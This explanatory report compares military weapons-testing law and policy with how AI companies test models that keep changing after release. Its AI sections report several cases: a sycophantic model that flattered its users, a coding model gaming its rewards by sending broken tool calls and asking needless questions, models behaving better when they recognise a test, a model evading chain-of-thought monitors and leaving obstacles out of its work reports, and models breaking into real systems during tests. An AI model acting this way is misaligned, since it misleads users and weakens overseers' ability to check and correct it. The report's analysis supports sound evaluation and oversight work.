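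A new enemy mine is much harder to plan for. The plan would save time on changes that the Army had foreseen, but those are rarely the urgent ones. Any other change would need a full review, which would take about five months at the FDA's 2024 pace, while patrols continued to encounter the new mine. The law's starting condition, that the product be safe without any changes, also offers less assurance in war. A scan reader that meets this condition will probably remain safe for some time because lung scars don't change in response to the software, but an enemy who learns how the mine detector works will try to make the unchanged version unsafe.

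The Army could write a plan that specifies only the kind of change it expects, such as retraining for any buried mine the radar can detect. The FDA is stricter. In its feeding-tube example, the company can't extend its software to detect collapsed lungs without a new submission, even if the software uses the same X-rays and the new function is just as accurate. An army might reasonably accept a broader plan, because people can also die while waiting for a review. But a broad plan gives reviewers less to examine beforehand, so safety depends more on the final test.

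That test needs correct answers to compare with. In the Fibresolve study, surgical samples supported the diagnosis in 284 of the 300 cases. Patrols rarely get such confirmation for a route the detector has cleared. Confirmation could also become rarer in medicine, because doctors use Fibresolve before deciding on invasive tests. If it spares many patients a biopsy, later versions will have fewer confirmed diagnoses to learn from.

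The need for secrecy would also make this approach harder for an army to use. The FDA wants the public to see a summary of the planned changes, the test methods and the required performance. If an army published the same information about a mine detector, its enemy would learn which mines the detector could not yet find and how many misses the testers would tolerate. Keeping the plan secret would prevent this, but the army would lose the outside scrutiny that publication brings.

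Even with a well-written secret plan, the Army would have too few mines to test on when a new type appeared. Engineers might recover only three in the first month, and driving over the same three repeatedly could not replace trials on other mines of that type.

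## How do AI companies test models that are already in use?

The maker of a popular chatbot has far more evidence to work with than the Army, which might have only three examples of a new mine to test. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025. Users can rate any answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI can change a model, try it on real users and withdraw it within days.

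### From candidate to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, engineers trained the model on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote answers and the training program scored them on several reward signals (such as whether they were correct, safe and popular with users). The program then adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers often tried many small changes separately and combined the successful ones into a single candidate update.

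The candidate then faced four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations measured its performance on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and other subjects.
- Expert testers on the staff spent time talking to it and judged whether its behaviour seemed right.
- Safety evaluations checked mainly whether it would help a malicious user, and a failure could block the release.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the candidate, and the company compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

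The first three resemble developmental testing. The A/B test is closer to operational testing, except that the users are also the customers. They have no acceptance test and get the new version when the company releases it.

The process had more stages by 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides it into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model stays in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that training runs have no internet connection and stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Staff can also halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI's employees use the model before customers do. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include a simulation of deployment built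 from the employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent.

Outside testers may have only a few weeks to test a model before its release. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, 22 days before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), when OpenAI's separate biological filters were off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with all the safeguards intended for the public refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably have been protected. The variants shared one underlying model, so testers could not have told them apart by its version number alone.

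Companies can also release a model in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organisations and then, over several days, to paying users. The company tests again when it changes a model that is already in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on one such update, covers the models' performance on cases that users had flagged.

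### The update that flattered its users

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, and by Friday everyone had it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, for instance for people in poor mental health or those emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

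By Sunday, complaints and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about another 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and the company believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For much the same reason, the FDA asks makers of medical devices to assess the combined effect of planned changes.

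Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

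The A/B test measured ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. Flattery can improve all of these, so adding users to the trial would only have shown with greater confidence that people liked being flattered. OpenAI had also partly trained the model to earn a thumbs-up and then counted thumbs-ups in the trial, which made the trial a poor check on whether that training had gone wrong. In the terms used by Richard and colleagues, the test conditions matched the field almost perfectly, but the measures did not capture what users needed.

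The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, but their warning looks clearer in hindsight than it would have at the time. They may have felt similar unease about updates that turned out well, and a company that acted on every such feeling would release very little.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination (making up facts), unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before the general release. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the update to be fairly subtle, but it said it would now announce small updates too and explain their known limitations.

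These changes would make the same fault less likely to recur. They would help less with a new fault that users also enjoy and that nobody has thought to test for. Hands-on testers are the best protection against that, provided the company is willing to delay a release based on their judgment.

### Learning from users every few hours

Cursor, a code editor, updates one of its models much faster. Its Tab feature predicts what a programmer will do next and offers a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains the next version on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions, and releases new versions throughout the day. A full cycle takes one and a half to two hours, according to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*.

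Cursor calls this online reinforcement learning, but it trains each version centrally and then sends it out. The method is therefore closer to very fast batch retraining than to a mine detector that learns separately on each vehicle. Cursor retrains quickly because programmers' reactions to the current version's suggestions become a poorer guide once a new version makes different ones.

The training aims to show a suggestion only when the programmer is likely enough to accept it. Rewards can produce such a threshold. Suppose the model earns *a* points for an accepted suggestion, loses *b* points for a rejected one, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

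*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). For example, if an acceptance earns three points and a rejection loses one, the model does best by staying silent unless *p* is above 25 percent.

Cursor reports that its new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30, and reject 49 instead of 70. The main benefit was therefore fewer interruptions to programmers' concentration.

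Acceptance does not measure whether the code is correct or secure. A programmer may accept a plausible line and discover weeks later that it loses customers' orders. By then the model has already been rewarded for that line, and may have been rewarded for thousands of similar ones. The model also gets no reward when a programmer rejects an unfamiliar suggestion that would have been useful.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small units of text a model processes) from people's work with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, and produces a new version every five hours. Each version must pass quality checks, including the company's CursorBench test, before users get it, according to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*.

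The gains in A/B tests were modest. daily.dev, summarising Cursor's post, reports that the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell 3.13 percent, and waiting time fell 10.3 percent. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than whether someone accepted it, because programmers delete code they find doesn't work, though edits with unnoticed security flaws also stay in.

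Composer also learned to game its rewards. It sometimes issued broken commands to its tools, which let it avoid a bad score, and it put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, since users couldn't dislike an edit it hadn't made. A benchmark of coding skill could easily miss these habits, because a model may learn to avoid writing code that it is still able to write.

Cursor has so many users that it can detect a tiny change in the acceptance rate within hours, but it is much less likely to trace a delayed fault to its cause. If a flaw is discovered three weeks after Composer wrote the code, the model may have gone through about 100 versions in that time. Cursor would need to record which version wrote each edit to know which one to examine.

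### When a model recognises the test

Some language models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Testers see this mainly in the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. A model might write that a task looks artificial or speculate about how it will be graded. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the test results are misleading.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) was released with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It reports more signs of such awareness than in the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to the main findings quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows these releases closely, expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve,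 so an unchanged score could hide a decline.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found little misbehaviour when it tested the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. But the model recognised tests so often that Apollo concluded this result did "not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way, Transformer reported.

A worst case shows how much evidence can disappear. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of real tasks. It recognises a share *r* of tests and always behaves well in those, but treats the others like real work. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only *p*(1 − *r*) of their tests. By the 3/*n* rule, *n* tests without misbehaviour support the claim that

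*p* ≤ 3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

If a model never recognises that it is being tested, 300 tests without misbehaviour put an upper limit of about 1 percent on its rate of misbehaviour in use. If it recognises 90 percent of the tests, the limit rises to 10 percent, and if it recognises all of them, the results provide no limit. Testers don't know what share of tests a model recognises, because it may recognise one without writing anything about it. They also can't assume that recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, since it may behave exactly as it would have otherwise.

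This uncertainty affects some of the most impressive results. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would attack targets outside their authorised scope. Without the safeguards used in its public products, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, and OpenAI reported a rate of zero for GPT-6 Astra. Six days after the release, OpenAI cautioned in the model's system card that the absence of failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

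Ordinary regression tests can still find faults. OpenAI, for example, discovered that its GPT-6.2 models were worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and adjusted what the models would refuse. To find subtler misbehaviour, testers can use tasks from real work, which should be harder for a model to distinguish from normal use. OpenAI did this when it simulated Codex traffic.

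The remaining check is to monitor models in use, but this is getting harder too. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on finished work. A company that monitors such a model therefore needs an independent record of its actions, such as which files it changed and which computers it contacted.

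### Tests that reached real systems

Models can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic explained that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions, as is standard when measuring what a model can do. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

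A fourth incident came to light in September. Anthropic had used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the search missed it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. Sampling is very unlikely to find incidents this rare. If each of the first three left a single transcript, someone who read 1,000 of the 141,000 at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing any of them.

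The incidents are a good argument for keeping some tests apart from real use. Continuous assessment combines the two, which works well when a test involves the same risks as ordinary operation. A test with the safeguards removed is more dangerous and needs an isolated environment. Telling a model that it is in a simulation doesn't isolate it, and may make it less careful. The test environment needs a physical or network barrier that works whatever the model believes, and someone should check the barrier before each test.

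Giving the work to a different organisation does not replace that barrier. The misconfiguration was in a third party's test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

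An outside organisation is more useful for finding out what went wrong. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it.

### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Independent evaluators can examine the confidential material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

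OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides Apollo Research and METR, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The terms of three of these arrangements, one at Anthropic and two at OpenAI, show how much they differ:

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
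|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redaction of certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
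| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) give the details of METR's access to Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the other two arrangements. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

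METR's work at OpenAI will cover misbehaviour during the company's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, the monitors meant to catch it. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is open to the old objection to testers who join the development work.

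In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics told NPR that the arrangements fell well short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

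Apollo also faces restrictions on how it can use the answers. For example, if an engineer mentions that the company skipped a test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits on access could still prevent a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

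Redactions can be extensive even when an assessor has good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and indicate which findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning. At OpenAI, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, including those on unreleased models, so at least one body besides the company's management can examine them.

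Time is another constraint. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, it will have a newer model before Apollo's four months are over, and Apollo's findings about particular models may be out of date when they appear. Findings about the company's methods should last longer. For example, if Transluce discovers that OpenAI's tests are poor at detecting deception, that will matter for every later model OpenAI tests the same way.

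## How much of the division is law, and what have military rules changed?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who assesses their models and can change the terms when they like. The Pentagon has less freedom with major weapons because Congress has written parts of the testing process into law. The rest is policy or habit, which the Pentagon can change on its own authority.

### What the statutes require

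Three sections of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the body of law on the armed forces, set the main requirements.

Section 139 provides for the independent test director, a post that dates from the 1983 reforms. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The services must give the director access to their test data and records. But the director may only advise on developmental testing, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the section, *Title 10, §139*.

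Section 4171, on operational testing, bars a major weapon from going beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batch, until it has completed an initial operational test. Under U.S. Code section 4231, one purpose of that batch is to supply the equipment for the test. The director must approve the test plan and its funding in writing before the test begins. Afterwards the director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirms that the "items or components actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon can't make its final decision on full production until Congress has received the report exactly as the Secretary of Defense received it.

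The phrase "actually tested" matters for a learning system because a report on version 7 of a mine detector is evidence about version 7, but the decision to go into full production covers the whole programme. Section 4171 doesn't require another operational test when version 8 arrives. It also doesn't stop troops from using a weapon before the test is complete, but if the Pentagon decides to field one early, the director has to report as soon as practicable.

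The same section bars the contractor's employees from helping conduct the operational test, except in jobs the Pentagon plans to give them in combat, such as maintenance. A company that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. Computer models, simulations and reviews of design documents can support the operational test but can't replace it.

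Section 4172 requires live-fire tests. Testers load a protected vehicle with fuel and ammunition as if for combat, then fire at it with weapons an enemy is likely to use. They test a missile by firing it at realistic targets. The Secretary can waive full tests, but must certify to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

Unlike section 4171, the U.S. Code's live-fire section requires new tests after some upgrades. An upgrade likely to affect survivability or lethality significantly needs its own live-fire tests before full production, and the Secretary decides which upgrades qualify. Thinner armour clearly could qualify, and so might a retrained model that chooses where a missile strikes its target, though the model's effect would be harder to judge in advance.

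As of 12 November 2026, the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* listed no amendment since 2021 to section 4171, the core of this law. There has been pressure to change it, however. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2026 proposed an "Alternative Test and Evaluation Pathway", at first for software, according to *After DOT&E*, a defence contractor's paper (Jones, 2025).

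Outsiders may not learn what the tests found even if the law stays the same. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon has ended its public weapons testing reports. Staff cuts have also let weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, according to Scanlon (2026) in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

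### What the Pentagon could merge without a new law

The statutes bar a major weapon's builders from judging it. They don't require developmental and operational tests to happen at different times, and they don't prevent the testers from sharing data.

Suppose the Army wanted to use a single two-week exercise for both developmental and operational testing. Ordinary soldiers would drive the detectors over realistic routes under a plan the director had approved. Government engineers could record radar signals for the developmental test while operational testers counted missed mines. The contractor's mechanics could repair the vehicles if they would also do so in war, but they couldn't score the results. Section 4171 would not stop the contractor from studying those results afterwards.

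The two kinds of tester would still have to agree on when the detector may change. If engineers corrected a fault on the first Wednesday, the exercise would cover two versions and produce less evidence about each. The testers could allow changes in the first week and none in the second.

Much of the existing coordination rests on policy. According to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's training university for buyers, Department of Defense Instruction 5000.89 requires a programme's test master plan to cover developmental, operational and live-fire testing together. The department's acting research and engineering chief and its operational test director both signed the instruction, which shows that their offices can write joint rules.

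| Feature of the division | Where it comes from | Can the Pentagon change it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| An independent test director | Section 139 | No |
| An operational test before full production of a major weapon | Section 4171 | No |
| Limits on the contractor's part in that test | Section 4171 | No |
| Live-fire tests | Section 4172 | Only through waivers for particular programmes |
| One master plan for all the tests | Instruction 5000.89 | Yes |
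| Developmental tests first, operational tests later, with separate evaluation plans | Policy and habit | Yes |
| Operational re-tests of later versions | Policy | Yes |

A mine detector may be too small a purchase to count as a major weapon. If so, section 4171 would not require an operational test before full production, and the Army would hold one because of policy.

The law is only a modest obstacle to merging the phases. A more serious problem for learning systems is that it requires so little testing once full production has begun. The Pentagon can fill that gap with policy, but its later leaders can remove the policy just as easily.

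### The 2023 proposal for a continuum

In 2023, Collins and Senechal proposed in *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* that testing should inform decisions from a system's earliest design until the end of its service. Collins was later the Pentagon's director of developmental testing.

They object to the serial model, in which contractor, developmental and operational tests follow one another as separate events. When operational tests reveal a serious fault, a programme usually has neither the time nor the money to correct it, so it often delivers a less capable system to meet its schedule. The serial model also makes no explicit allowance for systems that learn. The Pentagon's existing "integrated testing" combines some of the phases, but they think it remains largely serial and still needs separate evaluation plans.

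Their alternative has three attributes:

- **Capability and outcome focused testing** means that even early tests provide evidence about the mission. The first drives over dummy mines would show whether a patrol could clear a road at a useful speed, as well as whether the radar met its specification.
- **An agile, scalable evaluation framework** is a plan that lists the decisions ahead, the information each one needs, and the test or simulation that will supply it. Officials would write it before the programme formally began and keep it up to date.
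- **Enhanced test design** treats all the tests as one series, so that early results shape later ones. Collins and Senechal mention Bayesian statistics as a way to combine the evidence.

They also name three enablers. The first is live, virtual and constructive testing, which mixes real equipment, people using simulators, and simulated forces. The second is a model-based environment, in which designers and testers share digital models of the system and its missions. The third is a workforce trained to use these tools.

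The aim is to test a model of the system before anyone builds it. Engineers could simulate radar echoes from plastic mines in wet clay, choose an antenna on that basis, and then bury real dummies to check the simulation. This would save a lot of time if the simulated clay behaved like real clay, but otherwise the engineers would optimise the detector for unrealistic soil. Collins and Senechal recognise this danger and want an agreed scale for how thoroughly a model has been validated. A major weapon would still need a field trial, because section 4171 doesn't accept simulation alone.

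The proposal is less useful for systems that learn in service. Collins and Senechal list such systems among the unsolved challenges and call for repeated testing throughout each system's life. But they don't explain how large a change should trigger a new test, or how much weight the old results should keep. Their next steps are mostly organisational, such as a roadmap and a core team to help selected programmes. They would begin with new programmes, so equipment already in the field would have to wait.

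### A manual for operational testers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is more specific. Since 9 December 2024, it has governed operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, whichever purchasing route a programme follows. Much of it corresponds to the steps of continuous assessment.

The programme manager must prepare a plan for the system's time in service, including the criteria that will trigger new operational or live-fire tests. The test strategy must include a plan to detect changes in the design or the environment that may require more testing, and must list the measures that testers will need to recheck as sensors, data and threats change. For the mine detector, these rules would require the Army to decide, before fielding it, what to do if a patrol dug up an unfamiliar mine.

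The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both measure the model in the same way. The fourth is an independent set that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the others. It must include unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones, and it should grow over time. The programme manager and the test organisations jointly appoint a "trusted agent", who helps maintain the test data.

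With both a shared and a withheld set, testers can check whether the developers fitted the detector too closely to data they knew. They would suspect this if the detector found 97 percent of mines in the shared recordings but only 85 percent in the withheld ones. The withheld recordings could also contain harder cases, so the testers should compare results on similar soils and mines before blaming the developers.

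Once the system is in the field, the test organisations must support monitoring and make it possible to detect data drift in time. The Department of Defense says this monitoring should include features such as automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Test plans must also state when and how often a model is retrained, even if this happens during the test, and how any change in performance relates to earlier results.

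These are substantial duties, but the manual sets no numerical thresholds for re-testing. One programme could re-test after a 2 percent fall in detection and another after a 20 percent fall, and both would comply. The programme manager writes the trigger criteria, and a manager who is behind schedule has a reason to make them loose. Someone outside the programme reviews the test strategy if the programme is under the director's oversight; otherwise, according to DAU, approval stays within the service.

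The monitoring rules also refer only to changes in design, environment and data, so monitoring that follows them could miss a change in an agent's behaviour caused by its growing memory.

### The AI that the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning because test procedures for it are the most mature. It "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The Department of Defense promised to update it when procedures for these types mature, but gave no date.

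This is a large exclusion. A mine detector that learns from labelled radar scans is covered, but an autonomous fighter that learned to manoeuvre by trial and error and a naval agent built on a language model are not. Testers find the behaviour of these excluded kinds of system hardest to predict. The omission matters more now that the Pentagon's AI strategy includes an "Agent Network" for command and control.

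Systems excluded from the manual must still be tested. A major weapon that uses generative AI still needs an operational test under section 4171, and the Pentagon's general test policy applies. But its testers can't rely on this manual's requirements for withheld data, drift detection or re-test triggers. The exclusion isn't entirely clear, because the manual includes instructions to plan for hallucinations, a typical fault of generative AI.

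Leaving these systems out is defensible, because if nobody knows how to test an agent properly, a detailed procedure could produce paperwork that looks like assurance. However, several of the manual's duties don't depend on how a model learned. A programme can withhold test data from the developer, set re-test triggers and preserve an earlier version whether its model is a simple classifier or a chatbot. The Pentagon could extend those duties to every kind of AI now and leave the harder questions of method for later.

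In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence published a broader rulebook, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It too is departmental policy, not statute. The American manual addresses operational and live-fire testing, while the British directive covers the whole life of an AI system and how teams should apply the ministry's ethical principles. It also makes senior officers in defence organisations responsible for AI, which clarifies whom to hold to account within the ministry. But an internal directive can't create a test director with a legal duty to report to the legislature, as section 139 does.

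### Advice for developmental testers

Developmental testers received two guidebooks in 2025. These are advice and, unlike the manual, impose no duties.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) urges testers to join a project early, because developers repeatedly retrain a model long before the product is finished. Its most useful technical advice is to measure average and worst-case performance separately.

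With conventional equipment, testers often try a few conditions and estimate the results in between. An aircraft's performance can change abruptly near the speed of sound, but engineers can use physics to predict where. They have no comparable theory for predicting where a machine learning model will fail. A detector might find 98 percent of mines at 10 percent soil moisture and 98 percent at 20 percent, yet fail badly at 15 percent. The possibility of such failures undermines the National Research Council's older advice to test a system at the edge of its abilities and interpolate to milder conditions, because a model may fail in some of those milder conditions too.

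Random tests can easily miss such failures. If a fault affects 1 percent of conditions, 60 randomly chosen tests have about a 55 percent chance of missing it (0.99⁶⁰). The guidebook therefore recommends using each result to choose the next test. If the detector gave a weak signal at 14 percent moisture, the next test might use 15 percent. Automated tools can do this quickly, but they need a simulation that someone has already accepted as realistic.

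The guidebook also notes that some systems continue to learn during operation, and calls for their regression tests to cover worst-case as well as average performance. This makes regression testing more work. A retrained detector could keep its 98 percent average while its worst failures moved from wet clay to gravel, so testers would have to search for the worst cases again as well as rerun the old ones. The Department of Defense left generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

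The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) acknowledges that traditional purchasing routes assume a system will not change after deployment and will need no further testing. When a system learns in use, test results are only a "snapshot".

The guidebook gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable at first, but the vehicle could then refuse to cross a ploughed field or a dirt road, so testers would need to find out what else the change had affected. Forbidding such learning is also risky, according to the guidebook, because an enemy may find it easier to exploit a system that always reacts the same way.

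The way equipment is used can change even if the equipment doesn't. The American GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was designed for fixed targets such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. With an autonomous system, there may be no operator to notice that a new use is failing, so testers would have to check whether it works.

The guidebook recommends several methods that could make frequent testing affordable, including code isolation, which separates safety-critical software from the rest so that minor changes need only limited tests. This works between components, so a programme could update the detector's map display without repeating the detector's mine trials, provided the display really is separate. It doesn't help with changes inside the detection model.

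Another method is to look for hazards before a test begins. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, identify control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause them. A team did this for an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after its mandatory safety reviews but before it flew. According to the Department of Defense, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. One issue was that it was sometimes unclear how control should pass between the human and the machine. This is only one case, and the quality of such an analysis depends heavily on the people who do it. But it suggests that a system can pass its required reviews and still have many hazards that a different method would find.

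The September guidebook also supports continuous testing by a single team. It says that current policy doesn't always allow this, that contracts may not fund it, and that hopes of combining contractor, developmental and operational testing efficiently "may be optimistic". For major weapons, contractors could belong to such a team during development, but the law would bar them from conducting the operational test.

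### Major weapons lag behind software

In a December 2025 audit, GAO examined how far programme rules reflected these ideas. The auditors compared Pentagon-wide and service policies with the methods of leading companies that bring complex products to market quickly. They also read planning documents from selected weapon programmes, visited a test organisation in each of the three military departments, and interviewed officials.

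They looked for four practices:

- involving testers early, when officials are still deciding how to buy a system
- testing repeatedly as the design develops
- using digital twins (virtual copies of a product) and digital threads (linked records of its design and test data)
- collecting users' opinions throughout

The policies for software and for urgent purchases contained some of this. Those for major weapons and for the "middle tier" of rapid prototyping and fielding largely did not, although these two routes account for most of what the Pentagon spends on buying weapons. The services' own policies generally went no further, and the auditors found the same gaps in the programmes' planning documents. A tank with an AI gunsight could therefore fall under the older approach even if its software changed as often as office software does.

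GAO's audit provides strong evidence of what the policies contain. Its evidence on the effects of changing them is weaker, because the audit compared documents with company practices and did not measure whether weapons became more dependable. The four practices are also mainly ways to develop a product faster. A programme could adopt all of them and still have no rule for re-testing a fielded model that had drifted.

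GAO made 13 recommendations, mostly asking the Pentagon and each military department to write the practices into their test policies. By March 2026 all 13 were still open, and the departments had given different answers and dates:

| Body | Reply | Date for new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon-wide offices | Agreed with all four | End of 2026 for test and engineering policy; January 2028 for purchasing policy |
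| Air Force | Partly agreed with all three | End of 2026 |
| Army | Agreed with all three | End of 2027 |
| Navy | Partly agreed with two and rejected one | End of 2027 for the two |

The Navy rejected a requirement for formal agreements on how testers would get continuing feedback from users. Instead, it planned to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to join their test planning teams, but gave no date for doing so. An invitation may be enough when a manager wants criticism, but it offers less protection when sailors have stopped trusting a system and the manager does not want to hear about it.

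The schedule is slow for systems that change so often. If the Army keeps to it, a mine detector updated every month will have gone through about 24 versions between the audit and the new policy.

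## Who would do continuous assessment, and who would judge the results?

Suppose a patrol digs up an unfamiliar mine on a route that version 7 of the detector had cleared. Somebody has to receive the report, decide whether to re-test the detector, run the tests, judge version 8 and release it. Under the older arrangement, the people who tested version 7 may by then be working on another weapon.

### Six jobs for one mine detector

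Continuous assessment creates at least six jobs. The Army could plausibly share them out like this:

| Job | Plausible holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the withheld test data | The Army's independent test agency | The programme office works with the developer every day and could let the data slip |
| Watching the fielded detectors | A small team in the programme office, with a trained tester in each unit | They know the equipment and see the logs first |
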